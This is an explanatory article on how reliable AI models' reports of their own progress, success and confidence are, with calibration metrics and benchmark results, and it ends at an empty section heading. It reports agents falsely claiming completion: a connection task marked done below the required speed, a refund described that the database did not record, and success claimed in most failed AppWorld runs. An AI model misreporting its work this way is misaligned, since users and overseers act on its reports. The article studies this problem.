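# Reliability of AI models' reports about their own progress and confidence on hard problems

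## What a model claims about its own progress, and how the claim is checked

An AI model working on a hard problem may write that its plan will probably succeed, that the solution is close, that the answer is correct or that the task is finished. People and software act on these self-reports. As Wang, Wang and Wu point out in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), many agent frameworks, the programs that run a model in a loop, let the model's own signal help decide whether a task continues or stops. To measure whether self-reports deserve this trust, a researcher can compare each one with a fact that the model did not write, such as the result of a hidden test or the contents of a database.

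A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing and produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A reasoning model is a language model whose training leads it to write out its working at length before it answers, and that text is its reasoning trace. An agent is a language model that acts in many steps with tools such as a terminal or a code editor. It issues a command, receives the result as text and continues from there until it stops or is interrupted.

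*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed software repair that several AI agents had expected to succeed. Before any code was written, an agent read the problem and estimated a 72% chance of success. Partway through, another agent reviewed the work so far, wrote that the coding agent "knows exactly what code to add", and estimated 78%. A reviewer of the finished patch (the proposed code change) estimated 92%, and another reviewer, told to look for bugs, still estimated 85%. None of these agents did the repair, but they all ran on the same underlying model as the agent that did, so this is close to asking a model about its own work.

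A reader can infer very little from a single remark like the one at 78%. The failure does not show that the number was wrong, since about 22 of every 100 tasks given an accurate 78% estimate should fail.

Optimistic remarks can also turn out to be correct. In August 2026, a team of agents running on Anthropic's model Claude spent eleven days writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Late on the last evening, one agent wrote "ROOT may be about to flip", meaning that the status of the final theorem might be about to change from open to proved. About a minute later, other agents read the status as proved, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. This remark was about as optimistic as the one about the repair, but it rested on different evidence. The Lean agent had just seen that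 the count of unproved statements beneath the final theorem was zero, which would be unlikely in a run still far from its goal. The agents that judged the repair could read the code but could not run the tests, and plausible patches appear in failed repairs as well as successful ones.

### Four kinds of self-report

A forecast gives the chance that the whole task will succeed, and the model makes it before the work starts or while it is under way. The 72% and the 78% were forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues call the quantity P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", and define it as

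$$P(\mathrm{IS}) = P(\text{an agent built on model } M \text{ succeeds at task } t \mid I)$$

where $I$ stands for the information available at the moment of asking: the task description and the existing code at the start, and part of the work as well later on. Only the outcome of the whole run settles a forecast. A clever step in the middle of a run that later fails does nothing for it. A single outcome settles it only weakly, too, because both success and failure are compatible with 72%. The usual remedy is to check forecasts in bulk, by collecting all those near 70% and counting how many of the tasks succeeded.

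A progress report states how near the solution is or how much work remains, such as "almost there", "60% done" or "two more days". One way to check it is to wait. A prediction of two more days can be compared with the time the work actually takes. If the run never reaches a solution, "almost there" was false, and "60% done" had no end point to be measured against.

The alternative is to compare the report with the state of the task when the model made it. Wang and colleagues did this on τ²-bench, a public test in which an agent serves simulated customers of a telecom company or a shop. They told the agent to end each message to the customer with one of four tags: gathering information, about to act, having changed something without finishing, or having nothing left to do. For every message, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and determined the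 true stage from its state before looking at the tag, so the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how the run was going. The method is coarse, because the environment's state is the same whether the agent is still gathering information or ready to act. Wang and colleagues therefore accept either tag before the first action. The stage also reflects only what the agent has done, not how hard the remaining work will be.

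That limit matters more for some problems than for others. A routine problem can be solved by known steps that each bring the solution nearer, so the number of finished steps is a fairly good measure of how much work remains. On an insight problem, the solver stays stuck until they see the problem in a different way. The count of finished steps can rise for hours without the solver getting any closer, and they may then find the solution in a single step.

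Stated confidence is the probability, expressed in words, that a model gives for an answer it has already produced being right. It is checked against the correct answer or a test that stands in for it. The 92% on the finished patch is an example. A language model also computes a probability for each piece of text it produces, and these internal probabilities may not match the percentage it writes.

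A completion claim is a model's statement that it has solved the problem or finished the task. It usually doesn't include a number, and it is true or false at the moment the model makes it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent working on a customer's slow data connection. The task required at least 200 megabits per second, but the agent called the function that declares a task done when the measured speed was 27.5, and the software ended the run. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer about a $686 refund to a card, although the airline's database had no record of it.

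The rate of false completion depends on the denominator. Wang and colleagues compute it both as a share of all the points at which they examined a run and as a share of the reports the model made. An agent that seldom reports anything can have a low rate by the first measure and a high rate by the second.

A check on a completion claim also has to rely on something other than the agent's own words, such as the contents of a database. The standard monitor is a second language model that reads the transcript and judges whether the agent succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that such judges systematically took a confident closing message as evidence of completion, and a run that ends in a false claim contains that kind of message.

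Even when a check is mechanical, someone has to define what "done" means. When the status of Fermat's Last Theorem changed to proved, the platform had checked each of some 30,000 statements separately, against the statements it depended on. About 25 minutes later, a Claude agent told the project's readers that the acceptance test, an independent recheck that would fetch the whole tree and recompile it from source, was still to come. The proof later passed that recheck. Until it did, the theorem was "proved on the platform", but nobody was entitled to rely on the claim that it had a complete formal proof.

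A model's success rate does not show how accurately it reports its progress. In one of the τ²-bench runs, the agent completed its task even though both of its mid-task tags placed it before its first action.

### When a statement carries information

A statement is evidence about success if it appears at different rates in successful and failed runs. Suppose an agent solves 20% of the problems it attempts. This share is called the base rate, and it is the best estimate of a run's chance of success when nothing else is known about the run. (The base rate was between 22% and 35% for the three models that Kaddour and colleagues studied on 100 software tasks.) Suppose also that the phrase "nearly there" appears in 90% of the successful runs and 80% of the failed ones.

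Out of 100 runs, 20 succeed, and 18 of those contain the phrase. The other 80 fail, and 64 of those contain it too. The phrase therefore appears in 82 runs, of which 18 succeed, so seeing it raises the estimated chance of success only from 20% to about 22%.

In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the rate of the statement among successful runs and $f$ its rate among failed runs, then

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{statement}) = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}$$

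How much the statement changes the estimated chance of success depends only on $s/f$, the ratio of its frequency in successful runs to its frequency in failed runs. Here the ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. A ratio of 1 would leave the base rate unchanged, however emphatic the wording. If only 10% of the failed runs contained "nearly there", the same phrase would raise the chance from 20% to 69%. A collection of success stories can't distinguish these two cases, because it shows only the phrase's frequency in successful runs, which is 90% in both.

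The absence of the phrase can be more informative than the phrase itself. In the example, the agent never writes "nearly there" in 18 runs, and only 2 of those succeed, a rate of about 11%, or roughly half the base rate. A high base rate can also make a nearly uninformative phrase look trustworthy. On easier problems, of which the agent solves 80%, a phrase with the same two rates comes before success 82% of the time. A user who works mostly on such problems will learn to believe the phrase, although it raises the chance of success by only two percentage points over the base rate.

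In practice, an agent's claim that it has completed a task can be nearly uninformative. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that on AppWorld, a suite of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents designed to give an explicit completion signal claimed success in 75.8% of their failed runs. Even if they also claimed success in every successful run, the claim would be only about 1.3 times as likely after a success as after a failure (1/0.758). For an agent that succeeds half the time, a claim of success would then raise the probability that it succeeded from 50% to 57%.

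A model's reports of doubt need to be checked against outcomes, just as its optimistic reports do. When Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates of success at several points during a run, the estimates tended to fall as the work went on, in successful runs as well as failed ones. The average for successes stayed within 0.05 of the average for failures throughout. A user who stopped runs because of such a decline would have stopped both good and bad ones.

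Both rates have to come from data, and published records often supply only one of them. The excerpts from the Fermat project come from a single run that reached its goal, and Claude chose most of them. They include examples of hopeful remarks before a success, but give no information about how often the same remarks appear in attempts that fail.

### Calibration and discrimination

Many self-reports include a probability, which allows a finer check of both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies of success. When a model assigns 80% to its answers, it should be right 80% of the time (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026). Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate successes from failures, regardless of how high or low they are overall. A model that gives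 12% to every problem it goes on to solve and 11% to all the others discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated.

Psychologists who study how people judge their own knowledge make the same distinction, calling calibration "metacognitive calibration" and discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity". The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* describes both people and language models as modestly good at both.

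For the formulas, let a model make $N$ reports, let $c_i$ be the probability in report $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for the verification of weather forecasts, is the mean squared distance between report and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. If the true chance of success is $p$, a report of $c$ has an expected score of

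$$p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

The term $p(1-p)$ comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no choice of report can reduce it. The term $(c-p)^2$ is the penalty for reporting a chance other than the true one. It is zero only when $c = p$, so overstating or understating the chance worsens the average score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration alone. One sorts the reports into $M$ bins by their stated probability, commonly ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap in each bin between the mean stated probability, $\text{conf}_m$, and the share of successes, $\text{acc}_m$. The ECE is the average of the gaps, with each bin weighted by the number $n_m$ of reports in it:

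$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\,\bigr|$$

Michael and colleagues add an eleventh bin for reports of exactly 100%, to measure how often answers given with complete certainty are correct. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so it does not distinguish an overconfident model from an underconfident one. They therefore also compute overconfidence, the mean stated confidence minus the share of correct answers.

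AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. The name comes from a graph, but the quantity has a simpler reading. Take every pair that consists of one success and one failure. The pair counts 1 if the success has the higher report, ½ if the two reports are equal, and 0 otherwise. AUROC is the average over all pairs:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

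Here $N_{+}$ and $N_{-}$ are the numbers of successes and failures, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Blind guessing gives a value of 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every success outranks every failure. Only the order of the reports matters, so halving every report would not change the value.

Two models attempt the same ten problems, and both solve the same three. Model A states 80% confidence every time. It is off by 0.2 on each solved problem and by 0.8 on each unsolved one, so its Brier score is (3 × 0.04 + 7 × 0.64)/10 = 0.46. The formula for the expected score gives the same total, with 0.21 from the uncertainty of the event and 0.25 from stating 0.8 when the success rate was 0.3. All ten reports fall into one bin, with a mean confidence of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.3, so the ECE is 0.50. The AUROC is 0.5 because all 21 pairs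 of a solved and an unsolved problem are tied.

Model B's reported confidence is 90% on the three problems it solves and 70% on the seven it doesn't. Its Brier score is (3 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.49)/10, or about 0.35. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the bin with three reports and 0.7 in the bin with seven, so the ECE is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.52. The AUROC is 1 because the solved problem has the higher confidence in all 21 pairs of a solved and an unsolved problem.

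For comparison, answering 30%, the base rate, for every problem gives a Brier score of (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09)/10 = 0.21.

| Reports on ten problems, three solved | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: always 80% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Model B: 90% on the solved, 70% on the others | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Fixed rule: always 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 |

Model B ranks the problems perfectly, but its numbers are misleading if read as probabilities, since it gives 70% to seven problems and solves none of them. Its ECE is slightly worse than that of Model A, whose reports do not separate the problems at all. A user who accepts every answer above 50% would accept all ten from either model. But a user with a record of Model B's past results would see that it solved the problems it rated at 90% and none of those it rated at 70%, and would accept only answers above 80%. The fixed rule has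 the best Brier score and ECE of the three but is useless for deciding which answers to check.

The ECE also depends on the bin edges. If a single bin held all ten of Model B's reports, their mean would be 0.76 against a success rate of 0.3, and the ECE would drop to 0.46 without any change in the reports.

Kaddour and colleagues found both poor calibration and poor discrimination. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model from OpenAI, reviewed patches for the 100 software tasks and gave them an average 73% chance of being correct, when 35% actually were. The ECE was 0.42. The AUROC was 0.58, with a margin of error from 0.46 to 0.70 because there were so few tasks, so the reviewers may have done no better than chance at telling good patches from bad ones. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated probabilities to observed frequencies, cut the ECE to 0.01. Anyone who has outcomes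 from similar earlier tasks can repair calibration this way, but rescaling can't improve discrimination because it leaves the estimates in the same order. If such a reviewer gives a patch a 92% chance of being correct, the base rate is a better starting point than that estimate.

### Easy tasks and late reports

An agent can achieve an AUROC well above 0.5 by telling easy tasks from hard ones, even if it can't tell which attempts at the same task will succeed. For example, an agent might attempt an easy task and a hard task ten times each, succeeding nine times on the easy one and once on the hard one. It reports 90% confidence in every attempt at the easy task and 10% in every attempt at the hard one. Pooling the twenty attempts gives 100 pairs of a success and a failure. The reports rank 81 pairs correctly, tie on 18 and rank one incorrectly, for an AUROC of 0.90. But because the reports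 are identical within each task, they don't distinguish its successes from its failures. They can help someone decide which task to hand over, but not whether to stop an attempt in progress.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates these abilities by restricting which reports are compared. Pooled AUROC compares every report from a successful run with every report from a failed run. Between-task AUROC first replaces each report with the average for its task, so that only differences in difficulty remain. Within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, so difficulty is held constant. In the two-task example, pooled and between-task AUROC are both 0.90, and within-task AUROC is 0.50.

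Depth, the number of steps a run has taken, can also inflate a score. Suppose a successful run ends after 5 steps and a failed run continues until it hits a limit of 20. The agent's stated confidence starts at the same value in both and drops by one point at each step, whatever happens. If each report is labeled with the outcome of its run, comparing the 5 reports from the success with the 20 from the failure gives an AUROC of 0.875, because most of the low reports come from steps that only the failed run reached. Yet the confidence depends only on the step count, so a user watching a run at step 4 would see the same number whether the run was going to succeed or fail.

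Late reports can be more reliable because by then an agent may have run tests and read the results. But a score that mixes late reports with early ones overstates how reliable the early ones are, and early on is when stopping a run that is going to fail would save the most.

Hathidara controls for depth with a stricter measure, depth-matched within-task AUROC, which compares two reports only if they come from the same task and the same step number. Hathidara also includes a baseline that ignores the agent and scores each report by its step number alone, with earlier steps scoring higher. On ALFWorld, a collection of text-based household tasks, this baseline reached a pooled AUROC of 0.82 over all steps, while the stated confidence of an agent without special training reached 0.74. At the first step, the baseline's AUROC is exactly 0.5 because every comparison is a tie, so depth cannot explain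 an AUROC above 0.5 there.

Kaddour and colleagues instead ask for an estimate when each run has used 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps, and score each point separately so that early and late reports aren't mixed. This method relies on hindsight, because nobody knows during a run how many steps it will take.

The depth-matched comparison also requires several attempts at the same task, including at least one success and one failure. In Hathidara's tests of the untrained agent, only 20 of 128 tasks met that condition. The comparison can't be made on a research problem that a model attempts only once.

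## Stated confidence in a finished answer

A model's confidence in a finished answer is easier to check than any report it makes during the work. Each answer has a single confidence score, so researchers don't need to separate early reports from late ones, and a benchmark (a standard set of questions with known answers) gives them hundreds or thousands of outcomes to compare with the scores.

Much of the optimism about stated confidence goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the format was suitable. The study mostly used the probability that the model computed for each possible answer, such as the letter B or the word "True", instead of asking the model to write a percentage. Chatbot users see only the model's words, so this result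 leaves open whether a model that writes "90% sure" is right nine times out of ten.

### Eleven models on six kinds of question

Michael and colleagues tested this on eleven models in a preregistered study. Five were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six were chat models, which answer with less working: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. All eleven date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the results describe models that newer ones have since surpassed.

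The questions came from six sets. BoolQ contains true-or-false trivia, SciQ science questions, SAT-EN reading questions from the American college admission test, and LSAT-AR logic puzzles from the law school admission test. For HaluEval, the researchers give the model a ready-made answer, which is false about half the time, tell it that the answer is its own, and have it state how likely the answer is to be correct. LifeEval, which they wrote themselves, contains questions about a person's age at death.

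The prompts asked for an honest probability between 0 and 1. On multiple-choice questions, the model had to give a probability for every option, and the researchers treated the option with the highest probability as its answer. They kept only the questions to which all eleven models gave a usable reply, which cut the LSAT set from 230 to 86.

On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The study's separate results for each model and question set, weighted by the number of questions, give lower levels of about 81% and 72%, but the same gap of nine points. The gap is therefore the safer figure to quote, and even the gap depends heavily on the mix of questions. These are the averages over the eleven models:

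| Question set | Questions kept | Mean stated confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 995 | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN | 173 | 82% | 94% |
| BoolQ | 2,503 | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT-AR | 86 | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval | 751 | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval | 1,790 | 69% | 52% |

The models were too cautious on the two easiest sets and too confident on the other four. A user who saw only the SAT results would conclude that these models understate their ability.

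The LSAT average combines two groups of models with very different accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and both Gemini models solved about 96% of the puzzles and stated 94% confidence on average. The other seven models solved 37% and stated 78%. Accuracy differs by 59 points between the groups but confidence by only 16, so a person who sees a confidence of around 80% can't tell which group the model belongs to. For example, o3 averaged 82% confidence and got nearly every puzzle right, while GPT-4o averaged 86% and got 36% right.

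### A test with adjustable difficulty

LifeEval varies the difficulty of its questions while keeping the subject the same, whereas comparing logic puzzles with trivia changes both. A prompt might state that an American man has reached the age of 25, ask how old he will be when he dies, and ask how likely the guess is to fall within five years of the truth. The permitted margin is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Government life tables give the true probability that a guess falls within the margin, so the score doesn't depend on when one particular man died. They also give the best possible score, which averages 56.8% over the whole set.

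With a margin of one year, the hardest version, the models stated 34.2% confidence when the actual probability was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, the easiest version, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on the hardest version and underconfident on the easiest because their stated confidence rose by only 46 points between the two, while the actual probability rose by 82.

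Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise without vanity if confidence follows accuracy only loosely. Confidence then changes less than accuracy does, so a drop in accuracy shows up mostly as overconfidence. Michael and colleagues consider this the simplest explanation for people and see the same loose relationship in the models. They add that a model may also lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing.

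The strength of the effect varies a great deal between models. Let $d$ be the difficulty of a question, defined as 1 minus the best achievable score, and let $k$ be the slope of overconfidence against $d$. If a model's guesses are close to the best available, its chance of being right is about $1-d$, and its stated confidence $c$ follows

$$c \approx \text{constant} - (1-k)\,d$$

The slope $k$ is 0 if confidence falls point for point as the question gets harder, and 1 if it doesn't fall at all. The average slope was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of almost exactly 1. Its stated confidence averaged about 80% and hardly depended on whether the guess had to be within one year or twenty.

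Only LifeEval allows a direct correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability of being right. That correlation shows the same split, averaging 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six chat models. The chat models also gave coarser numbers. On LifeEval, 91.4% of their reports were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. People round in the same way, and rounding loses little information as long as the rounded number still changes when the problem does.

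The figure of 0.94 probably makes the reasoning models look better than they are, because the life tables are public and some of the models seem to have learned them. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning for specific table values. It found strong evidence of them in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. A model that remembers the table can look up its chance of being right, which is impossible on a problem that nobody has solved. But the two Claude reasoning models showed almost no signs of recalling the table, and on the questions where they showed none, their slopes were 0.18 and 0.26, compared with 0.60 to 0.99 for most chat models on their own questions without such signs. Some of the advantage is therefore real, at least on a task whose difficulty is this visible. The model can see from the prompt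 how narrow the margin is, whereas a hard mathematics problem can look much like an easy one.

### Why hard problems are the severe test

Tests on easy questions can't show whether a model lowers its confidence when problems get harder. A model that always claims 100% confidence has a calibration error of only four points if it solves 96% of the problems, but 92 points if it solves 8%.

OpenAI's o1 came close to this. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested four OpenAI models on an easy benchmark and a very hard one. GSM8K contains simple math word problems. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains 2,500 questions, written by specialists in dozens of fields to be as hard as possible while still having a definite answer. After each answer, the model stated its confidence as a percentage.

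| Model | GSM8K: correct | GSM8K: stated | HLE: correct | HLE: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96% | 100% | 8% | 93% |
| o3-mini (text questions only on HLE) | 96% | 100% | 13% | 96% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 99% | 18% | 77% |
| o3 | 97% | 84% | 20% | 55% |

When the questions changed from school arithmetic to specialist problems, o1's accuracy fell by 88 points but its confidence fell by only 7. With o3, confidence fell by 29 points, which is a clear improvement, but accuracy fell by 76.

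Even o3's improvement is doubtful evidence of self-knowledge. Han and colleagues compared each model with a baseline that kept its answers but replaced its stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100. o3's calibration error was 34 points, against 36 for the random numbers, and the difference was not statistically significant. Its confidence was spread almost evenly over the whole range, and the researchers saw no strong relation when they plotted accuracy against confidence. The other three models did much worse than random numbers because their stated confidence was, on average, far above their accuracy. On a test where most answers are wrong, a model can lower its calibration error just by stating lower confidence, even if that confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

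Stated confidence also varies little in newer and smaller open models. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a large set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and wrong answers received the same few high values as right ones. After Qwen3-8B was trained with rewards for honest confidence, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the MinervaMath benchmark than on the easier Math500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the exact numbers may not carry over.

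### Humanity's Last Exam, 2025 to 2026

HLE has tracked stated confidence since its release in January 2025, which makes it the best available record of change over time on expert-level questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, reported low accuracy and poor calibration for the leading models. Scale Labs, one of the test's two organizers, reports on its public ranking page, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, that the initial results had accuracies under 10% and calibration errors above 80%.

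HLE measures calibration with a relative of the ECE. It squares the gap in each bin before averaging, and then takes the square root:

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps extra weight. The ranking lists each model's accuracy and this error, but not its average stated confidence. For the four OpenAI models above, accuracy plus error comes within about three points of the confidence that Han and colleagues measured, because nearly all of the models' error was overconfidence. The last column below uses this sum as a rough estimate of the other models' average stated confidence. The estimate will be too high for any model that is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others.

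The values for August 2025 come from an earlier version of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* ranking. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale's figures for named models from 2026, as of May 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy plus error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 8.0% | 83 | 91 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 20.3% | 34 | 54 |
| Most accurate in August 2025 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
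| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 83 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97 |
| Second most accurate, September 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 67 |
| Most accurate, September 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 94 |

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy has narrowed but not closed, and higher accuracy alone could explain most of the narrowing. A model that stated 94% confidence on every question would have an error of 86 points if it solved 8% of them and 39 points if it solved 55%. The model now at the top of the ranking has an error of exactly 39 points. Its makers may have taught it a great deal about the subjects without making its confidence any more informative.

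Accuracy also predicts calibration poorly among the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a calibration error of 51 points, while the model just above it, with almost the same accuracy, has an error of 20. A model that is right half the time and states random confidence would have an error of about 29 points, or somewhat less by Scale's method. The error of 20 is better than that and is the most encouraging result in the ranking, but a model that said "67%" every time could also achieve it. AUROC would show whether the model tends to be less confident in its wrong answers, but the ranking doesn't include it. Some newer entries, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 (46.1% accuracy), lack even a calibration error.

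Two features of HLE make models look worse than they are, and the first is how its questions were selected. The organizers sent a question to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it or, on multiple choice, had done no better than chance. If a perfectly calibrated model stated 90% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and got 900 right, a test made up of the 100 it missed would show 90% confidence and zero accuracy. The models used to filter questions in 2024 were therefore bound to look overconfident on HLE, even if they were well calibrated in general. Models from 2026 were not used in the filtering, so their results are a fairer test, although they may repeat some of the earlier models' mistakes.

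Errors in the answer key can also make models look overconfident, because a model that confidently gives the right answer is marked wrong if the official answer is incorrect. According to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organization FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. Scale had already removed the errors found through a public bug bounty in April 2025, and the Center for AI Safety now releases a continually revised version of the test. But if one official answer in ten were wrong across the whole test, correcting them all would raise a model's accuracy by at most ten points, and the most accurate model would still overstate its chances of being right by nearly thirty points.

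The Center for AI Safety includes miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam among the six tests in its index of risky behavior, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Stating uniformly lower confidence improves a model's result on a test like this, so a company could lower its model's score on the risk index without making the model any better at recognizing a wrong answer.

### What remains of the claim from 2022

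The claim that models mostly know what they know has held up when results are averaged. Stated confidence rises with accuracy across the six question sets of Michael and colleagues, and every OpenAI model compared on GSM8K and HLE was less confident on HLE, the harder test. When the question makes a task's difficulty plain, the stated confidence of the better reasoning models closely matches the true probabilities.

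The original claim has held up badly on questions at the edge of what a model can do, where the stated confidence is usually far too high. Han and colleagues found only one model, o3, whose confidence was spread out, and that confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Overconfidence also persists on questions with listed options, the kind on which the original claim rested. The seven models that found the five-option LSAT puzzles hard still overestimated themselves by about 40 points.

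Stated confidence is therefore most accurate on problems the model nearly always gets right, where users need it least, and less accurate on the hard problems where they want to use it.

### Whether the number depends on the question

The wording of a prompt can change the confidence a model states, so one could object that all these percentages are artifacts of the prompt and that a better question would produce more accurate ones. On GSM8K, o3 got 97% of the answers right but stated only 84% confidence, with an error of 24 points. When Han and colleagues also asked o3 to explain its confidence score, its stated confidence rose to 90% and the error fell to 9 points, while accuracy stayed at 97%. Although o3 never supplied the explanation, it stopped giving scores below 50%.

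A small change of wording removed more than half of o3's calibration error without changing what the model could do. The same change did not improve the calibration of o1, o3-mini or o4-mini, whose errors stayed at three or four points. It helped o3 by raising its confidence on a test where it had been underconfident. On HLE, where o3 was already overconfident, an equal increase would have made its calibration worse. The experiment supports the objection about the overall level of stated confidence, but it gives no reason to think that rewording would make confidence fall as problems get harder.

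LifeEval tests that second point better because its questions share the same wording and differ only in age, sex and permitted margin. Overconfidence still grew as the margin narrowed. The SAT and LSAT sets also shared a format, with a probability for every option, yet the models were on average underconfident on one and overconfident on the other. If the format alone caused the error, it should have had the same direction on both.

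The same model can nevertheless be underconfident on one task and overconfident on another. On the SAT questions, Claude Sonnet 4's stated confidence was 83% and its accuracy was 99%. On HaluEval, where it had to judge answers that the prompt presented as its own, its stated confidence averaged 96% although barely half of the answers were true, while o3's averaged 54% on the same answers. Adjusting Sonnet 4's numbers upward based on the SAT results would have made its HaluEval estimates even worse. A correction for overconfidence has to be based on questions of the same kind and difficulty, posed in the same way.

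Another option is to use the probabilities that the model computes for its answer instead of its stated confidence, as Kadavath and colleagues did. The evidence on whether this works better is mixed. The Association for Psychological Science cites work by Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) in which these probabilities matched accuracy better than stated confidence. Michael and colleagues compared the two for GPT-4o and both Llama models and mostly found that the stated numbers did slightly better. This may be because their models wrote out their reasoning first. Once the text contains "therefore the answer should be: C", the model will give the letter C a very high probability even if the reasoning was unsound. Most modern models reason before they answer, so this problem affects the models that people would use on hard questions.

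A researcher can also ask the same question many times and treat the share of matching answers as the confidence. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which this method was better calibrated than stated confidence on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They did not use it on HLE because it would have taken about 100 times as much computation. That may be acceptable for a factual question that takes a second to answer, but for a problem that takes a model hours, a single confidence estimate would require about a hundred attempts of that length.

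## Forecasts of success before and during a long task

Forecasting success is harder than judging a finished answer because there is no answer yet to inspect. Before the work starts, a model has only the task description and whatever it has learned about its own abilities. Partway through, it can also inspect its work so far, but the outcome still depends on later steps, including whether it notices and recovers from its mistakes.

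People also use forecasts differently. Confidence in an answer helps someone decide whether to accept it, while a forecast helps them decide whether to start the work, continue it or stop. For these decisions, the level of the forecast matters as well as the ranking. If a success gains $G$ and a failure costs $L$, an attempt with a chance of success $p$ pays off on average only if

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

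If a failure costs as much as a success earns, accepting a task is profitable on average when the chance of success is above 50%. If a failure costs nine times as much, the threshold is 90%. A model that forecasts a 75% chance of success on tasks but solves only 35% of them would accept them at equal stakes and lose money. The same reasoning applies to continuing a run, except that only the remaining costs count, because the effort already spent can't be recovered.

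One way to forecast success on a long task is to multiply the chances of success at each step, but this compounds small errors. An agent with a 95% chance of success at each of 20 independent steps has about a 36% chance of completing them all. If it estimates 97% per step, its forecast is 54%, which is 18 points too high. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this effect and an opposing one. Steps tend to succeed or fail together, since a run that has gone well will probably keep going well, and treating them as independent makes the forecast too low. On short chains of questions, overconfidence at each step had the larger effect. On the longer household tasks of ALFWorld, the dependence between steps was also substantial.

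### Taking on work when failure is costly

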